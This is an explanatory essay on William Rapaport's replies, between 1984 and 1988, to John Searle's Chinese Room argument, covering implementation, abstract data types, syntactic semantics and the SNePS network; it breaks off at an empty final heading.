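# William Rapaport's replies to John Searle's Chinese Room argument, 1984 to 1988

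## What did Searle argue, and how did Rapaport come to answer him?

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment about whether a computer could understand language. The American philosopher John Searle introduced it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), published in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. A person who knows no Chinese follows English rules for manipulating Chinese characters to give answers that pass for a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding. The journal printed 27 commentaries with the article, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, and many more replies followed, including some by William Rapaport, a philosopher who became a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Buffalo. Between 1984 and 1988 he argued that brains and computers could both realise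 understanding, and that manipulating symbols can be enough for meaning.

### The room

Searle aimed the argument at what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has a mind, so that its program also explains how people understand. He had no objection to "weak" AI, which treats the computer as a tool for stating and testing hypotheses about the mind. His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story never says whether he ate the hamburger, but people who are asked answer that he didn't. Schank's kind of program gave the same answer by drawing on stored information about what happens in restaurants. Searle thought that his argument did not depend on the details of this program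 and would apply to any computer simulation of a mental process.

Strong AI drew on the Turing test, which the British logician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the test, an interviewer questions a computer and a person without knowing which is which. Turing held that if the interviewer cannot tell them apart by their answers after a reasonable time, we should count the machine as thinking. Searle designed his Chinese Room to pass this test.

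Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and is not confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. People outside hand him three batches of Chinese characters, which, unknown to him, are some background information, a story, and questions about the story. They also give him rules in English, which he understands. The rules tell him how to match characters in one batch with characters in another, and which characters to hand back when he receives certain others. The rules are formal, meaning he can apply them by looking only at the characters' shapes. After a while he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

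In a comparison that retellings often omit, the same people also give Searle stories and questions in English, which he answers as a native speaker. To someone outside the room, his English and Chinese answers are equally good, but he understands only the English stories. Since he does everything with the Chinese that Schank's computer does with its stories, he concludes that the computer doesn't understand its stories either.

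Strong AI makes two claims. The first is that the right program is sufficient for understanding. Searle thought his example refuted this, because the program runs and there is no understanding. The second is that programs are at least part of what goes on when people understand. He admitted that he had not shown that the second was false, and said only that nobody had given a reason to believe it.

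Searle denied that anything could think solely because it runs a certain program. He accepted that machines can think, because brains are machines and they think. He also held that a man-made machine might think if it duplicated what he called the causal powers of the brain, meaning whatever it is about the brain that produces mental states.

The rest of the dispute relies on three terms. Syntax is the relations among symbols and the rules for manipulating them by their form alone. Semantics is the relation between symbols and what they mean. Intentionality is the property of being about something, which thoughts and sentences have. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, for example, whereas a vague anxiety is about nothing in particular. The person in the room has the syntax of the Chinese characters but not their semantics, and Searle thought the same was true of every computer.

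### The 1982 version

Two years later Searle gave a shorter statement in The New York Review of Books, in a review of an anthology by Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett. He drops the three batches and imagines himself sitting among boxes of Chinese symbols with a rule book, which tells him, for instance, to put the "squoggle-squoggle" sign after the "squiggle-squiggle" sign. People pass symbols in and he passes symbols out. He could pass the Turing test for Chinese without understanding any Chinese, and he concludes that "no formal program by itself is sufficient for understanding". He rejects the Turing test along with strong AI, because the system passes the test without the mental state it is supposed to reveal.

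The same review describes a machine that Rapaport would return to repeatedly. Searle imagines a computer built from millions of old beer cans, which levers and windmills bang together in a pattern matching the firing of neurons in a thirsty brain. At the end, a can pops up with "I am thirsty" written on it. Searle points out that strong AI requires this machine to be thirsty, and doesn't merely allow that it might be, because on that view there is nothing more to thirst than the program.

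Rapaport (1985), in *Machine Understanding and Data Abstraction In Searle's Chinese Room*, called the 1982 version of Searle's argument "clearly invalid" because it generalizes from one person in one room to every possible program. At most, he wrote, the experiment might show that one particular program is insufficient. A different program might attach meanings to the symbols, and the attaching would itself be an algorithm. His charge is a bit hasty, because his quotation from Searle omits the clause meant to justify the generalization: an agent could always, in principle, go through the steps of a program and still not understand. Searle would say the same of a program for attaching meanings, but whether he'd be entitled to depends on whether the person's failure to understand shows that nothing else in the room understands either.

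### Two early replies

According to the systems reply, the person is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese though the person alone does not. In 1980 Searle answered by imagining that the person memorises the rules and symbols, does the calculations in his head and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system doesn't either.

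A defender can reply that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle answered that the two are very different, since the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He argued that inferring understanding from the Chinese subsystem's right answers assumes the point in dispute. He thought the same reasoning would also credit a stomach with understanding, because it takes things in, transforms them and puts things out, and at some level of description runs a program. The stomach is a fair challenge to anyone who relies on inputs and outputs alone. The memorising argument is weaker, because it assumes that a person must understand whatever a system inside him understands, which the defender of subsystems denies.

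According to the robot reply, a program shut up in a box has no meanings for its symbols, but it would have them if the computer were put inside a robot with a television camera to see through and limbs to act with, because the program would then be connected to the things the symbols stand for. Searle first answered that this gives up strong AI, since it makes understanding depend on causal relations with the world as well as on manipulating symbols. He then imagined the room, with himself in it, inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know either of these things, and he goes on matching shapes and understands no more than before.

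### Four premises and two arguments

By 1984 Searle had boiled his case down to numbered premises. They appear near the end of the second chapter of *Minds, Brains and Science*, a short book that grew out of his Reith Lectures for the BBC. Rapaport (1988), in *To Think or Not to Think*, a long review of the book, sets them out one by one. Slightly reworded, they are:

1. Brains cause minds.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
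3. A program's formal, or syntactic, structure defines it entirely.
4. Minds have semantic contents.

Searle's first conclusion, that no computer program is sufficient by itself to give a system a mind, follows from premises 2, 3 and 4. If some program were sufficient, a system running it would have semantic contents, since minds have them (premise 4). But the program supplies only syntax, since it is defined entirely by its syntactic structure (premise 3). Syntax would therefore be sufficient for semantics, which premise 2 rules out.

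The reasoning is valid if "semantics" means the same thing in premises 2 and 4. The argument then depends mostly on premise 2. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* notes that the room is usually taken as the support for that premise. Searle went further in the book and called premise 2 a logical truth. If he was right, the room only illustrates a premise we should already have known to be true.

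This derivation does not use the premise "Brains cause minds." Searle needed that premise, together with the derivation's conclusion, to argue that brains cannot produce minds solely by running a program. He also needed it to argue that anything else that caused a mind would need causal powers at least equivalent to a brain's.

Rapaport saw that two separate, though related, lines of thought were running together here, and he wrote each out as an argument of its own. He called one the argument from biology:

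- Computer programs are non-biological.
- Mentality is biological.
- Therefore, no non-biological program can exhibit biological mentality.

The other he called the argument from semantics:

- Computer programs are purely syntactic.
- Mentality is semantic.
- Syntax alone is not sufficient for semantics.
- Therefore, no computer program can exhibit mentality.

The argument from semantics reaches Searle's first conclusion from the same premises in a different order. The argument from biology is more of a reconstruction. Rapaport thought Searle had to be relying on something like it to explain what was wrong with the beer cans. As it stands, its conclusion is modest because it leaves open whether there could be non-biological mentality, and Rapaport thought there could.

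It also makes Searle sound stricter about materials than he was. In 1980 he allowed that Martians might have intentionality with brains made of different stuff, and compared this to asking whether photosynthesis could work with some chemistry other than chlorophyll's. He required the brain's causal powers, in whatever material. But Searle never specified what these powers are, as Rapaport complained in 1985, and Rapaport considered this the biggest gap in the argument.

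Separating the arguments matters because an answer to one does not answer the other. If Rapaport showed that silicon or beer cans could house a mind as well as neurons can, Searle could still say that a program, even one running on neurons, supplies only syntax. And if symbol manipulation turned out to be enough for meaning in general, someone might still hold that only certain materials can do the manipulating in the right way. Rapaport therefore needed two replies. He replied to the argument from biology with an account of how different materials can implement one abstract description, which he borrowed from the computer scientist's notion of an abstract data type. He replied to the argument from semantics with a theory that the semantics needed for understanding is itself a kind of syntax.

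### Rapaport's route to the argument

Rapaport's training had prepared him for both. He earned a doctorate in philosophy from Indiana University in 1976 under Hector-Neri Castañeda (Rapaport 2018). His dissertation, *Intentionality and the Structure of Existence*, dealt with what it is for a thought to be about something. He then taught philosophy at the state university's college at Fredonia, and took a year's leave to study computer science and AI at Buffalo. In 1984 he earned a master's degree in computer science under Stuart Shapiro. His work for that degree concerned programs that are at least supposed to have beliefs, and specifically how a question-answering program can represent the beliefs of its users, of other systems and of itself (Rapaport, *Publications*).

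Rapaport came to the Chinese Room argument by commenting on a paper by David Cole, who had attacked Searle with a thought experiment of his own. He gave the comments on 26 April 1984 at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association's Western Division. According to a footnote in *Searle's Experiments with Thought* (Rapaport 1986), they were an earlier version of that article.

In *Searle's Chinese-Room Argument*, a reading list for his AI students, Rapaport warns them that he is "merely a minor player in the game of Searle-bashing". His replies from 1984 to 1988 were the following.

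- **1985**, "Machine Understanding and Data Abstraction in Searle's Chinese Room". A five-page paper for cognitive scientists, in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's conference at Irvine. It argues that there can be an abstract, computational notion of understanding which computers can implement as well as brains.
- **June 1986**, "Searle's Experiments with Thought", for the readers of the journal *Philosophy of Science*. Rapaport finds that several recent objections to Searle miss the point, and offers what he considers a stronger one, which turns on a distinction between "syntactic" and "semantic" understanding.
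- **Summer 1986**, "Philosophy, Artificial Intelligence, and the Chinese-Room Argument", in *Abacus*, a magazine for computer professionals. He wrote it for a general audience. It explains Searle's argument and answers it by way of abstract data types.
- **1988**, "Syntactic Semantics", a technical chapter of some fifty pages in James Fetzer's collection *Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*. It answers the argument from semantics with the help of SNePS, the Buffalo group's program for storing and reasoning with knowledge as a network of linked nodes.
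- **December 1988**, "To Think or Not To Think", the review of Searle's book, for the philosophers who read *Noûs*. It takes on both arguments, treats abstract data types more formally than the *Abacus* article had, and prints some of Searle's own responses in its footnotes.

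## Must a mind be biological? Rapaport's argument from implementation

In 1980 Searle credited the brain with causal powers that no program could supply, but he didn't specify them. Rapaport looked for them in Searle's later book *Intentionality* (1983), where Searle wrote that the operations of the brain cause mental states and the structure of the brain realises them. In his 1985 paper Rapaport argued that "realises" here means roughly what computer scientists mean by "implements", and that the causal powers have no role in a proper account of implementation. He presented the argument to general readers in *Abacus* the following summer, and the magazine printed letters about it in 1987. Rapaport (1987), in *A Computational Theory of Natural-Language Understanding*, summed up these papers by calling the biological issue "beside the point". He wrote that any device that implements an algorithm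 for successfully processing natural language can be said to understand language, whatever its physical make-up.

### Stacks, arrays and lists

An abstract data type is a data structure that a programmer defines only by the operations it allows, without specifying what to build it from. Rapaport's example was the stack, which works like a stack of cafeteria trays, where the last tray on is the first one off. A program can *push* a new item onto the top or *pop* the top item off, but can't reach any other item.

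The programming language Pascal has no built-in stacks, but it has arrays, which are rows of numbered cells. In *Implementation is semantic interpretation*, Rapaport (2005) showed how to make a stack out of an array. Cell 0 is the top of the stack. Pushing an item moves everything in the array along one cell and puts the new item in cell 0. Popping takes the item out of cell 0 and moves everything else back one cell. If A, B and C are pushed in that order, the cells hold C, B, A, and the first pop returns C.

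A linked list can do the same job. Each item has a pointer to the next. Pushing adds an item to the front, and popping removes and returns the first item. The other items don't have to move, but they still come out in the same order as from the array.

That order carries over from the abstract stack to both versions, but other properties don't. A stack has no maximum size, whereas a Pascal array has a fixed one, so the programmer has to decide what happens when a program pushes an item onto a full array. A program could also access items in the middle of the array, and the array works as a stack only as long as no program does this. A stack must have a top, but an array has one only because the programmer treats one end as the top.

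Rapaport concluded that implementing an abstraction differs from being an individual of a species. An individual has all the essential properties of its species, but an array can implement a stack, which is unbounded, without being unbounded itself. One abstract data type can also implement another, as when a linked list implements a stack. Something else must then implement the list, and so on down to electronic signals.

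Rapaport thought that implementation also exists outside computing. An orchestra implements a musical score. Any sequence that satisfies Peano's axioms, the standard axioms for arithmetic, implements the natural numbers. Water and alcohol both implement the abstraction "liquid". His central claim was that understanding is also an abstraction, a computational one that both brains and computers can implement. An array and a linked list work differently, but both can implement a stack. Similarly, he argued, a computer might understand Chinese differently from a person, but both would understand it.

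### Hamlet and the engine

Searle described the mind and the brain as two levels of one system, in which the lower level both causes and realises the higher one, just as a lattice of molecules does for the solidity of an object. Rapaport objected that Searle was using "mental state" for two different things and needed three levels. The top level is the abstraction, which we can describe without mentioning any material. The bottom level is the physical medium, and the implemented phenomenon lies between them. In a production of *Hamlet*, the character Hamlet is the abstraction, Laurence Olivier is the medium, and Olivier playing Hamlet is the implemented phenomenon. For the mind, the corresponding three are understanding in the abstract, a brain, and the actual understanding that goes on in that brain.

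Rapaport applied this to Searle's example of an internal combustion engine. In Searle's diagram, electrons moving between electrodes cause hydrocarbon molecules to oxidise. One level up, a rise in temperature causes an explosion in the cylinder. Each event at the lower level also "causes and realizes" the one above it. Rapaport split the upper level into the abstract notion of a rise in temperature and the actual rise in this cylinder, and did the same for the explosion. With these distinctions, he found that the word "causes" covered four relations.

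| Relation | In the engine | Rapaport's account of it |
|---|---|---|
| Causation-1 | Electron movements "cause" the actual rise in temperature | Not causation at all |
| Causation-2 | Electron movements cause oxidation | Ordinary physical causation |
| Causation-3 | The actual rise in temperature causes the actual explosion | Derived from causation-1 and causation-2 |
| Causation-4 | Rises in temperature, in the abstract, cause explosions | Holds when causation-2 links the things that realise the two abstractions |

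The argument depends on causation-1 because Searle said this relation held between the brain and the mind. On Rapaport's account, the actual stack in a running program is just the array under another description. The array therefore can't cause the stack the way one billiard ball makes another move, which takes two separate events. Similarly, the electron movements and the actual rise in temperature are one event described in two ways. Rapaport compared causation-1 to what the philosopher Jaegwon Kim called "Cambridge dependency". For example, when your sister marries, you become an in-law, but the wedding doesn't physically affect you. Rapaport preferred a related notion from Castañeda. He concluded that the "requisite causal powers" are simply the ability to realise an abstraction, and that talk of causality is a red herring.

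This seems a fair point about the word "cause", but Searle could give up the word and keep his position. If brains implement understanding rather than cause it, some property of neurons still makes them able to implement it, and we can still ask whether beer cans have that property. The three levels allow for minds in other materials but don't show that any particular material would work.

### The charge of circularity

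Searle held that intentionality must be biological because only certain biological systems have the right causal powers. In 1980 he described these as the powers to produce perception, action, understanding, learning and other intentional phenomena. Rapaport called this "nothing if not circular", since it says that brains can produce intentionality because they have the power to produce intentionality. He also pointed out that Searle, in the 1983 book, called mental states as real as any "other" biological phenomena, such as digestion and photosynthesis. The word "other" perhaps assumes the point in dispute, that mental states are biological.

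Searle's account is circular as an explanation, but he may not have meant it as one. He took it to be an empirical fact that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality, and said it followed trivially that any other mechanism would need powers equal to the brain's. "Causal powers" is then a placeholder for something neuroscience has yet to find. There's nothing wrong with using a placeholder, but until someone identifies the powers, nobody can use the term to show that beer cans lack them, and Rapaport was right that Searle had given no reason of this kind. Since an array doesn't need every property of a stack to implement one, a beer-can machine also wouldn't need every property of a brain.

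### Thirsty beer cans and simulated hurricanes

Searle imagined a computer made of beer cans that simulates a thirsty brain, and he denied that it would be thirsty. Rapaport suggested in 1985 that it "simulatedly feels simulated thirst", and held that the simulated feeling of simulated thirst is thirst. By the same reasoning, simulated understanding is understanding. The computer's thirst might not feel like a person's, because the two are physically different, but he counted both as thirst.

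The usual objection is that a simulated hurricane doesn't get you wet. Rapaport replied in 1988 that it will "get a simulated you simulatedly wet", and would be a poor simulation if it didn't. He counted real and simulated hurricanes as two implementations of an abstract notion of a hurricane. This is hard to accept for hurricanes, and he didn't insist on it. He argued that even if simulated things are not usually the real thing, minds may be an exception. A conversation with a computer that passed the Turing test might teach you something, and the simulation would then have a real effect on you, just as a photocopy of Searle's book gives you the same information as the book.

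Rapaport later offered a better example. He had taught with a Macintosh program that simulated the P88, a computer that didn't exist. A student could write a P88 program to add two integers, type in 2 and 3, and get 5. Although the P88 was simulated, the program really did add the numbers. A simulated computation is still a computation, and Rapaport thought the same was true of anything that works with information, including minds.

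The P88 example works because we count anything that reliably turns 2 and 3 into 5 as adding. The dispute is over whether understanding is like that. The photocopy counts against Rapaport, since it gives you all of Searle's information without understanding any of it. So learning something from a machine doesn't show that the machine understood it. Rapaport admitted in 1988 that the case needed a subtler argument than he could give there.

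### Learning to use a microcomputer

If understanding is something that a system implements, we need to know which system in the Chinese Room implements it. In Rapaport's version of the systems reply, the person in the room acts as the interpreter, the part of a computer system that carries out a program's instructions. The interpreter, the algorithm and the stored data together understand Chinese. Rapaport also rejected Searle's comparison with English, because the person answers the English questions without a rule book. A fair comparison would be an English room with explicit rules for English. Rapaport thought that we can do without such rules only because we have already internalised, or "compiled", our own.

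In a note, Rapaport described buying a new microcomputer. He carefully followed the directions for "opening windows" and "editing", and the machine responded as if he knew what he was doing, but he didn't understand any of it. He wondered whether Searle might be right after all. Once the steps became second nature, he found that he did understand them. He thought the difference was that he had memorised the instructions. He took this to support, at least partly, the systems reply, which holds that any understanding belongs to the person, the algorithm and the room together.

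The story is more useful against Searle's answer to the systems reply, that a person could memorise all the rules and still understand nothing. Rapaport memorised his rules and did come to understand. But he had advantages that the person in the room lacks, since his instructions were in a language he knew and he could presumably watch what each command did to the screen. He may have learned what "opening a window" meant partly by seeing windows open, and not just by memorising the steps. The person in the room never finds out what any of the Chinese characters mean.

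### Searle's private answer

Searle read Rapaport's comments and replied in a private communication, which Rapaport printed in the notes to the 1988 review. Searle made four points:

1. Brains do in fact produce mental phenomena, including consciousness.
2. Anything else that produced them would need powers to match the brain's, as he had already argued.
3. Whether a given system has those powers is an empirical question, and this goes for "beer cans, silicon chips, green slime, or any other hunk of junk". Searle thought it "preposterous" to suppose that beer cans could be conscious, but he put this forward as an empirical claim.
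4. No system could have those powers solely by running a program.

Rapaport accepted the first two points with caveats. He held that, at best, human brain processes produce human mental phenomena, and that they do so by implementing those phenomena, not by causing them. This changes the question in the third point. To find out whether a system is conscious, we ask whether it satisfies the abstract description of consciousness. We look at its inputs and outputs and, if we want more than the right behaviour, at the processes in between. Rapaport wrote of the beer cans that "what seems preposterous to Searle seems obvious to me."

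Searle's third point leaves open the possibility of minds in silicon, much as his remarks about Martians did in 1980, so the disagreement is over the fourth point. Rapaport's note doesn't answer that point separately, and the three levels can't answer it, because Searle based it on the claim that programs have syntax but no semantics.

### Is understanding like a stack?

Rapaport's argument depends on the premise that we can describe understanding fully in abstract, computational terms. If we can, the rest follows easily, so nearly all the difficulty is in establishing this premise. Rapaport imagined that scientists had found a set of algorithms that account for cognition and evidence that the brain implements them, and that engineers had then implemented the algorithms on a supercomputer. The supercomputer would have a mind "by hypothesis".

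In its favour, Rapaport suggested that any theory of the human mind precise enough to be correct might also be precise enough to program. The exception would be if some part of the mind couldn't be formalised, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus believed, but Rapaport saw no reason to expect this. He also noted that cognitive science takes the computational description of thought as its working hypothesis. That makes the idea reasonable to investigate, but isn't evidence that it's true. The point about precision isn't enough either, because a theory of digestion could be precise enough to program, and the program still wouldn't digest food.

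Searle would deny that understanding is the kind of abstraction a program can implement. He could even use one of Rapaport's own examples. Anything that stores items and returns them in the right order is a stack, so a program can provide one. Water and alcohol, however, are liquids because of how their molecules behave. Many materials can be liquid, but running a program isn't enough to make one, even if the program calculates the movements of water molecules. Searle could say the same of minds while agreeing with Rapaport that they needn't be made of neurons.

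Rapaport claimed less for his machines than the term "strong AI" might suggest. He thought the physical medium was essential to *human* minds, so the beer cans would have a mind but not a human one. In 1985 he also allowed that pain and other felt qualities might be exceptions to his account, resulting from the physical or chemical properties of whatever has them, although he thought a functional description might well cover them too. His account left room for such exceptions because every implementation has properties that come from its material, such as the fixed size of an array used to implement a stack, and the way pain feels could be one of them. By 1988 he placed both pain and thirst closer to the "body" side of the mind–body problem and no longer regarded them as good examples for an argument about meaning.

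The concession is consistent with the rest of his theory, but if the feel of pain can depend on the material, Rapaport needs a reason to think that understanding doesn't. His reason was that understanding consists in relations among symbols, which can be the same in any material. If understanding also requires conscious experience, it may depend on the material too.

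## Can manipulating symbols be enough for meaning? Rapaport on syntax and semantics

Rapaport's account of implementation did not answer Searle's other argument, that a program has syntax but no semantics, whatever it runs on. He began to answer it in 1984, in his comments on David Cole's paper.

### Cole's conscious neurons

In "Thought and Thought Experiments" (1984), Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, each neuron is aware of firing and of squirting chemicals at its neighbours, but none understands English. The neurons would find it implausible that together they produced someone who did, but they would be wrong. Cole therefore suggested that we shouldn't trust the intuitions of whatever carries out a process, such as the man in the Chinese Room.

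Rapaport complained in "Searle's Experiments with Thought" that recent objections to Searle missed the point, and Cole's case seems open to the same complaint. The case suggests that a whole can understand what its parts don't, which helps the systems reply, but it doesn't explain how Chinese characters could come to mean anything to the whole.

Rapaport's own objection relied on a distinction between semantic and syntactic understanding, which he explained more fully in later papers. In *How to Pass a Turing Test* (2000), he described semantic understanding as understanding one domain in terms of another. A learner might understand a Chinese sentence by matching it with an English one, for example, but only if the learner already understands English. If understanding English required a third language, that would require a fourth, and so on. Rapaport concluded that the series has to end with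 a domain that we understand in terms of itself, by knowing how its parts relate to one another. He called this syntactic understanding, and in *Yes, She Was!* (2010) he cited the 1986 article for it. In chess, for example, a player understands the knight by knowing how it moves and captures, and the knight doesn't need to stand for anything.

The regress shows that we must understand something without translating it into something else, but not that we do so by knowing relations among symbols. Rapaport needed a further argument for that, since Searle could say that we understand our native language without translating it because of what our brains are like.

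### External and internal semantics

In his 1988 review of Searle's book, Rapaport distinguished two meanings of "having semantics". *External semantics* links a system's internal symbols to objects outside it. *Internal semantics* links those symbols to one another. He then asked which kind people have.

Rapaport didn't know how people could link their words directly to outside objects, but if they can, he saw no reason why a computer couldn't. In 1987 he reported that his colleague Stuart Shapiro had suggested a computer would need only a camera and a pointing finger, because it could then "see" and "point" to whatever it was talking about.

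Rapaport thought that people never have direct access to outside objects. When someone sees a hamburger, it causes an internal representation, and the person links the word "hamburger" to that representation. In his view, people have one network of symbols for words and another for what comes in through the senses, and words get their meaning from the links between the two. Since both networks are inside the system, a program can make these links by manipulating symbols. Rapaport called this theory syntactic semantics.

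In *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room* (2007), Rapaport put the argument in terms of sets. We start with a set of words, a set of objects, and a relation that matches words with objects. This relation is semantic under Charles Morris's 1938 definitions, in which semantics studies relations between two sets and syntax studies relations among the members of one set. We then replace each object with the system's internal representation of it, and put the words and representations in one set. The relation now matches members of the same set, so it is syntactic.

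Rapaport took an example from the psychologist Stanislas Dehaene, who argued that people may represent numbers as words, as Arabic numerals, and as positions on a mental number line. The number line gives the other two their meaning, although the same kind of neuron implements all three. Searle himself had remarked in the book under review that the brain converts every kind of input into one medium, the rate at which neurons fire.

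The crucial step is replacing objects with representations. A critic will say that "hamburger" means the thing people eat, not a representation of it in somebody's head. Rapaport replied that we have direct access only to the representations, and he supported this with a version of the argument from illusion. In the traditional version, a straight stick looks bent in water, but nothing outside us is bent, so what we are directly aware of must be inside us. Many philosophers reply that we do see the stick, and that the internal state is part of how we see it. If they are right, Rapaport has to fall back on external semantics and Shapiro's camera.

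### Logical truth or empirical falsehood?

Searle called "syntax is not sufficient for semantics" a logical truth, whereas Rapaport called it "empirically false". Rapaport still distinguished syntax from semantics, and in 2000 he wrote that he spent hours every semester trying to get students to see the difference. He thought Searle's premise depended on what "semantics" means.

If semantics is external, Searle's premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics is nearly true by definition, since relations among symbols don't by themselves determine which objects the symbols stand for. If semantics is internal, the premise implies that no set of links among symbols, however rich, could provide the semantics needed for understanding. A definition can't settle that claim. We would have to test it by studying people or building a system, and Rapaport set out to build one.

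He also thought that people were a counterexample, because they understand language by relating internal symbols to one another. We can observe that people understand language, but Rapaport's account of how they do it is a theory, which Searle rejected. "Empirically false" therefore seems too strong for the evidence Rapaport had in 1988. He had a better case for the weaker claim that the premise isn't a logical truth.

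### What "bachelor" means to a program

SNePS, the Buffalo group's program, stores information as nodes joined by labelled arrows called arcs. It represents "humans are mammals", for instance, with one node for the class of humans, another for the class of mammals, and a third for the proposition, which has arcs to the other two. Each class node also has an arc labelled "lex" that leads to the English word. That word shows the user what the node stands for. For the system, however, the node's meaning is its place in the network of all the nodes and arcs connected to it.

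In the 1987 report, Rapaport worked this out for the word "bachelor". Suppose a system has encountered the word in several sentences, such as "John is a bachelor" and "no women are bachelors". Removing the word from each sentence leaves a set of frames, such as "John is a ..." and "no women are ...s". Rapaport's other frames come from statements that bachelors are men, that they are unmarried, and that a particular man is a bachelor.

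These frames and others like them are what "bachelor" means to that system. Rapaport adapted the idea from the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong, who held that we can think about objects whether or not they exist. On a Meinongian theory, "bachelor" might mean an object made of two properties, being male and being unmarried. Rapaport replaced the properties with sentence frames so that the meaning could change as the system learned. A new sentence might add a frame, but sentences that didn't change the meaning could be left out.

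This seems to put too much into the meaning, since the fact that John is a bachelor is not part of what the word means. Rapaport's remedy was a procedure he had published in 1981 for picking out a definition. The system would collect everything in the network that involved "bachelor", leaving out empty truths such as "bachelors are bachelors". It would then look for the statement from which it could deduce the most others. Rapaport expected this to be "bachelors are unmarried males". From that statement, the system can deduce that bachelors are unmarried. If the network also records that Barbara is a woman and that no women are male, the system can deduce that Barbara isn't a bachelor. It can deduce that John is a bachelor only if we read the statement in both directions, so that every unmarried male counts as a bachelor.

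SNePS couldn't yet do this. It could hold a conversation in a fragment of English. It turned typed sentences into pieces of network, and it answered questions by searching the network and drawing inferences. A member of the group had written a preliminary tool that asked the user for grammatical information about unfamiliar words. The program could also describe certain nodes in English, to a limited extent. Rapaport planned for it to guess an unknown word's part of speech, correct the guess when parsing failed, and refine its grasp of the word from later uses. The group wanted it "ultimately" to produce definitions. The program couldn't process visual input, so it had none of the sensory symbols that the theory links to words.

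The report therefore shows how a system could store and use relations among words, but it isn't evidence that such a system understands them. Rapaport called the project a test of whether symbol-manipulating systems can understand language. But Searle had already assumed that the room gives perfect answers in Chinese, so even complete success would not have persuaded him.

### The hamburger and the robot

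Searle had objected that putting the computer in a robot would only give the man inside more symbols. In the 1984 book, he imagined the robot picking up a hamburger, which causes the man to receive the symbol for "hamburger." The man doesn't know what caused the symbol, so he can't tell what it means. Searle thought that the robot's dealings with the world were irrelevant unless "some mind or other" represented them, and that syntax alone couldn't represent them.

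Rapaport asked why the robot couldn't have symbols that represented the source of other symbols. One symbol could stand for the hamburger and another for the event of picking it up, and the program could link them. He also asked how people do it, if not in this way.

The man in the room wouldn't understand these extra symbols either. In 2007 Rapaport answered that the man doesn't have to, since nobody expects a computer's processor to know what it is processing. This answer makes the robot reply depend on the systems reply, and it won't persuade anyone who thinks nothing in the room understands.

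Rapaport's statement of his own view raises a further difficulty. He wrote in 1988 that a string of words has meaning when it belongs to a network of other strings "linked to direct causal representations of the world". If the causal links are necessary for meaning, then manipulating symbols isn't enough, and Searle was right that the robot reply gives up strong AI. If they aren't necessary, the network looks like a dictionary that defines every word using other words. Someone who knew none of the words could look up definitions forever without learning what any of them meant.

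When Rapaport took up the dictionary problem in 2007, he pointed out that dictionaries can contain pictures, and that the brain is a closed system too, since everything we learn ends up as neuron firings. However, light and sound make neurons fire, and a dictionary has no such contact with the world. Rapaport can reply that the brain has only the firings to work with, but to defend strong AI he must also say that their causes make no difference to whether the brain understands.

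### A Korean authority on Shakespeare

Rapaport (1988), in *Syntactic semantics*, distinguished understanding a subject from understanding the language the information comes in. He imagined a Korean scholar who knows no English and has read Shakespeare only in Korean translation. The scholar writes essays about the plays in Korean, and the essays, which other people translate into English, earn him a reputation as an authority. Jahren (1990), in *Can semantics be syntactic?*, calls this case the "Korean Room" and defends Searle against it.

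The scholar seems to understand Shakespeare even though he doesn't understand English. Rapaport used the case to argue that a system can understand what it receives by working with its own internal version of it. His 1987 report similarly described understanding someone as mapping that person's words into one's own concepts. A program would do something similar when it turns English sentences into a network.

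The case is convincing mainly because the scholar already understands Korean. He reads Shakespeare in translations that have meaning for him, whereas Searle argues that nothing inside a computer has meaning for the computer. The example shows that understanding doesn't require access to the original language, but it assumes that the internal language is meaningful.

### Rapaport's verdict on the four premises

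Searle demanded in 1988 that anyone who challenged his argument specify which axioms and which derivations they were challenging, in a passage that Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, quotes. Rapaport did this in his review the same year, taking the premises one by one:

1. **Brains cause minds.** He rejected this, since he held that brains implement minds.
2. **Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.** He held that, for the purposes of understanding, it is sufficient.
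3. **A program's syntactic structure defines it entirely.** He thought this might be acceptable, but noted that computer scientists have theories of what programs mean. Denotational semantics, for example, treats a program's meaning as a mathematical object, such as the function it computes.
4. **Minds have semantic contents.** He thought this depended on whether the contents are internal or external.

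Because Rapaport rejected the second premise, he saw no reason to accept Searle's conclusion that no program is sufficient for a mind. He even thought it plausible that brains produce minds solely by running a program, provided that "produce" means "implement".

Rapaport's brief comment on the fourth premise matters because Searle's derivation works only if "semantics" means the same thing throughout. If it means internal semantics, the fourth premise is hard to deny and the dispute is about the second. If it means external semantics, the second premise holds, since a program needs something like a camera to connect it to the world, and Searle's conclusion follows if minds must have external contents. Giving computers sensors might therefore produce robots that understand, but it wouldn't show that a program is sufficient by itself. Rapaport can show that only if internal semantics is enough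 for a mind.

### Does the comparison with people prove it?

Rapaport remarked that if people can link symbols to objects, so can computers. He admitted that this might be unsatisfying, and said only that it was at least as strong as Searle's own arguments about how brains give rise to minds. The remark is still useful because it shifts the burden of proof to Searle, who would have to say what a person with eyes has that a robot with cameras lacks.

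Rapaport wanted a stronger conclusion about internal semantics. By 2007 he was arguing that symbols must be enough for understanding because they are all that any thinking system gets. This follows only if nothing else about people matters to understanding. But people also have living brains and conscious experience, and Searle thought the computer lacked the brain's causal powers. If Rapaport is right about perception, people understand without direct access to objects, so a computer's lack of such access can't be a reason to deny that it understands, though it could still lack something else that understanding requires.

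### The numeral 6

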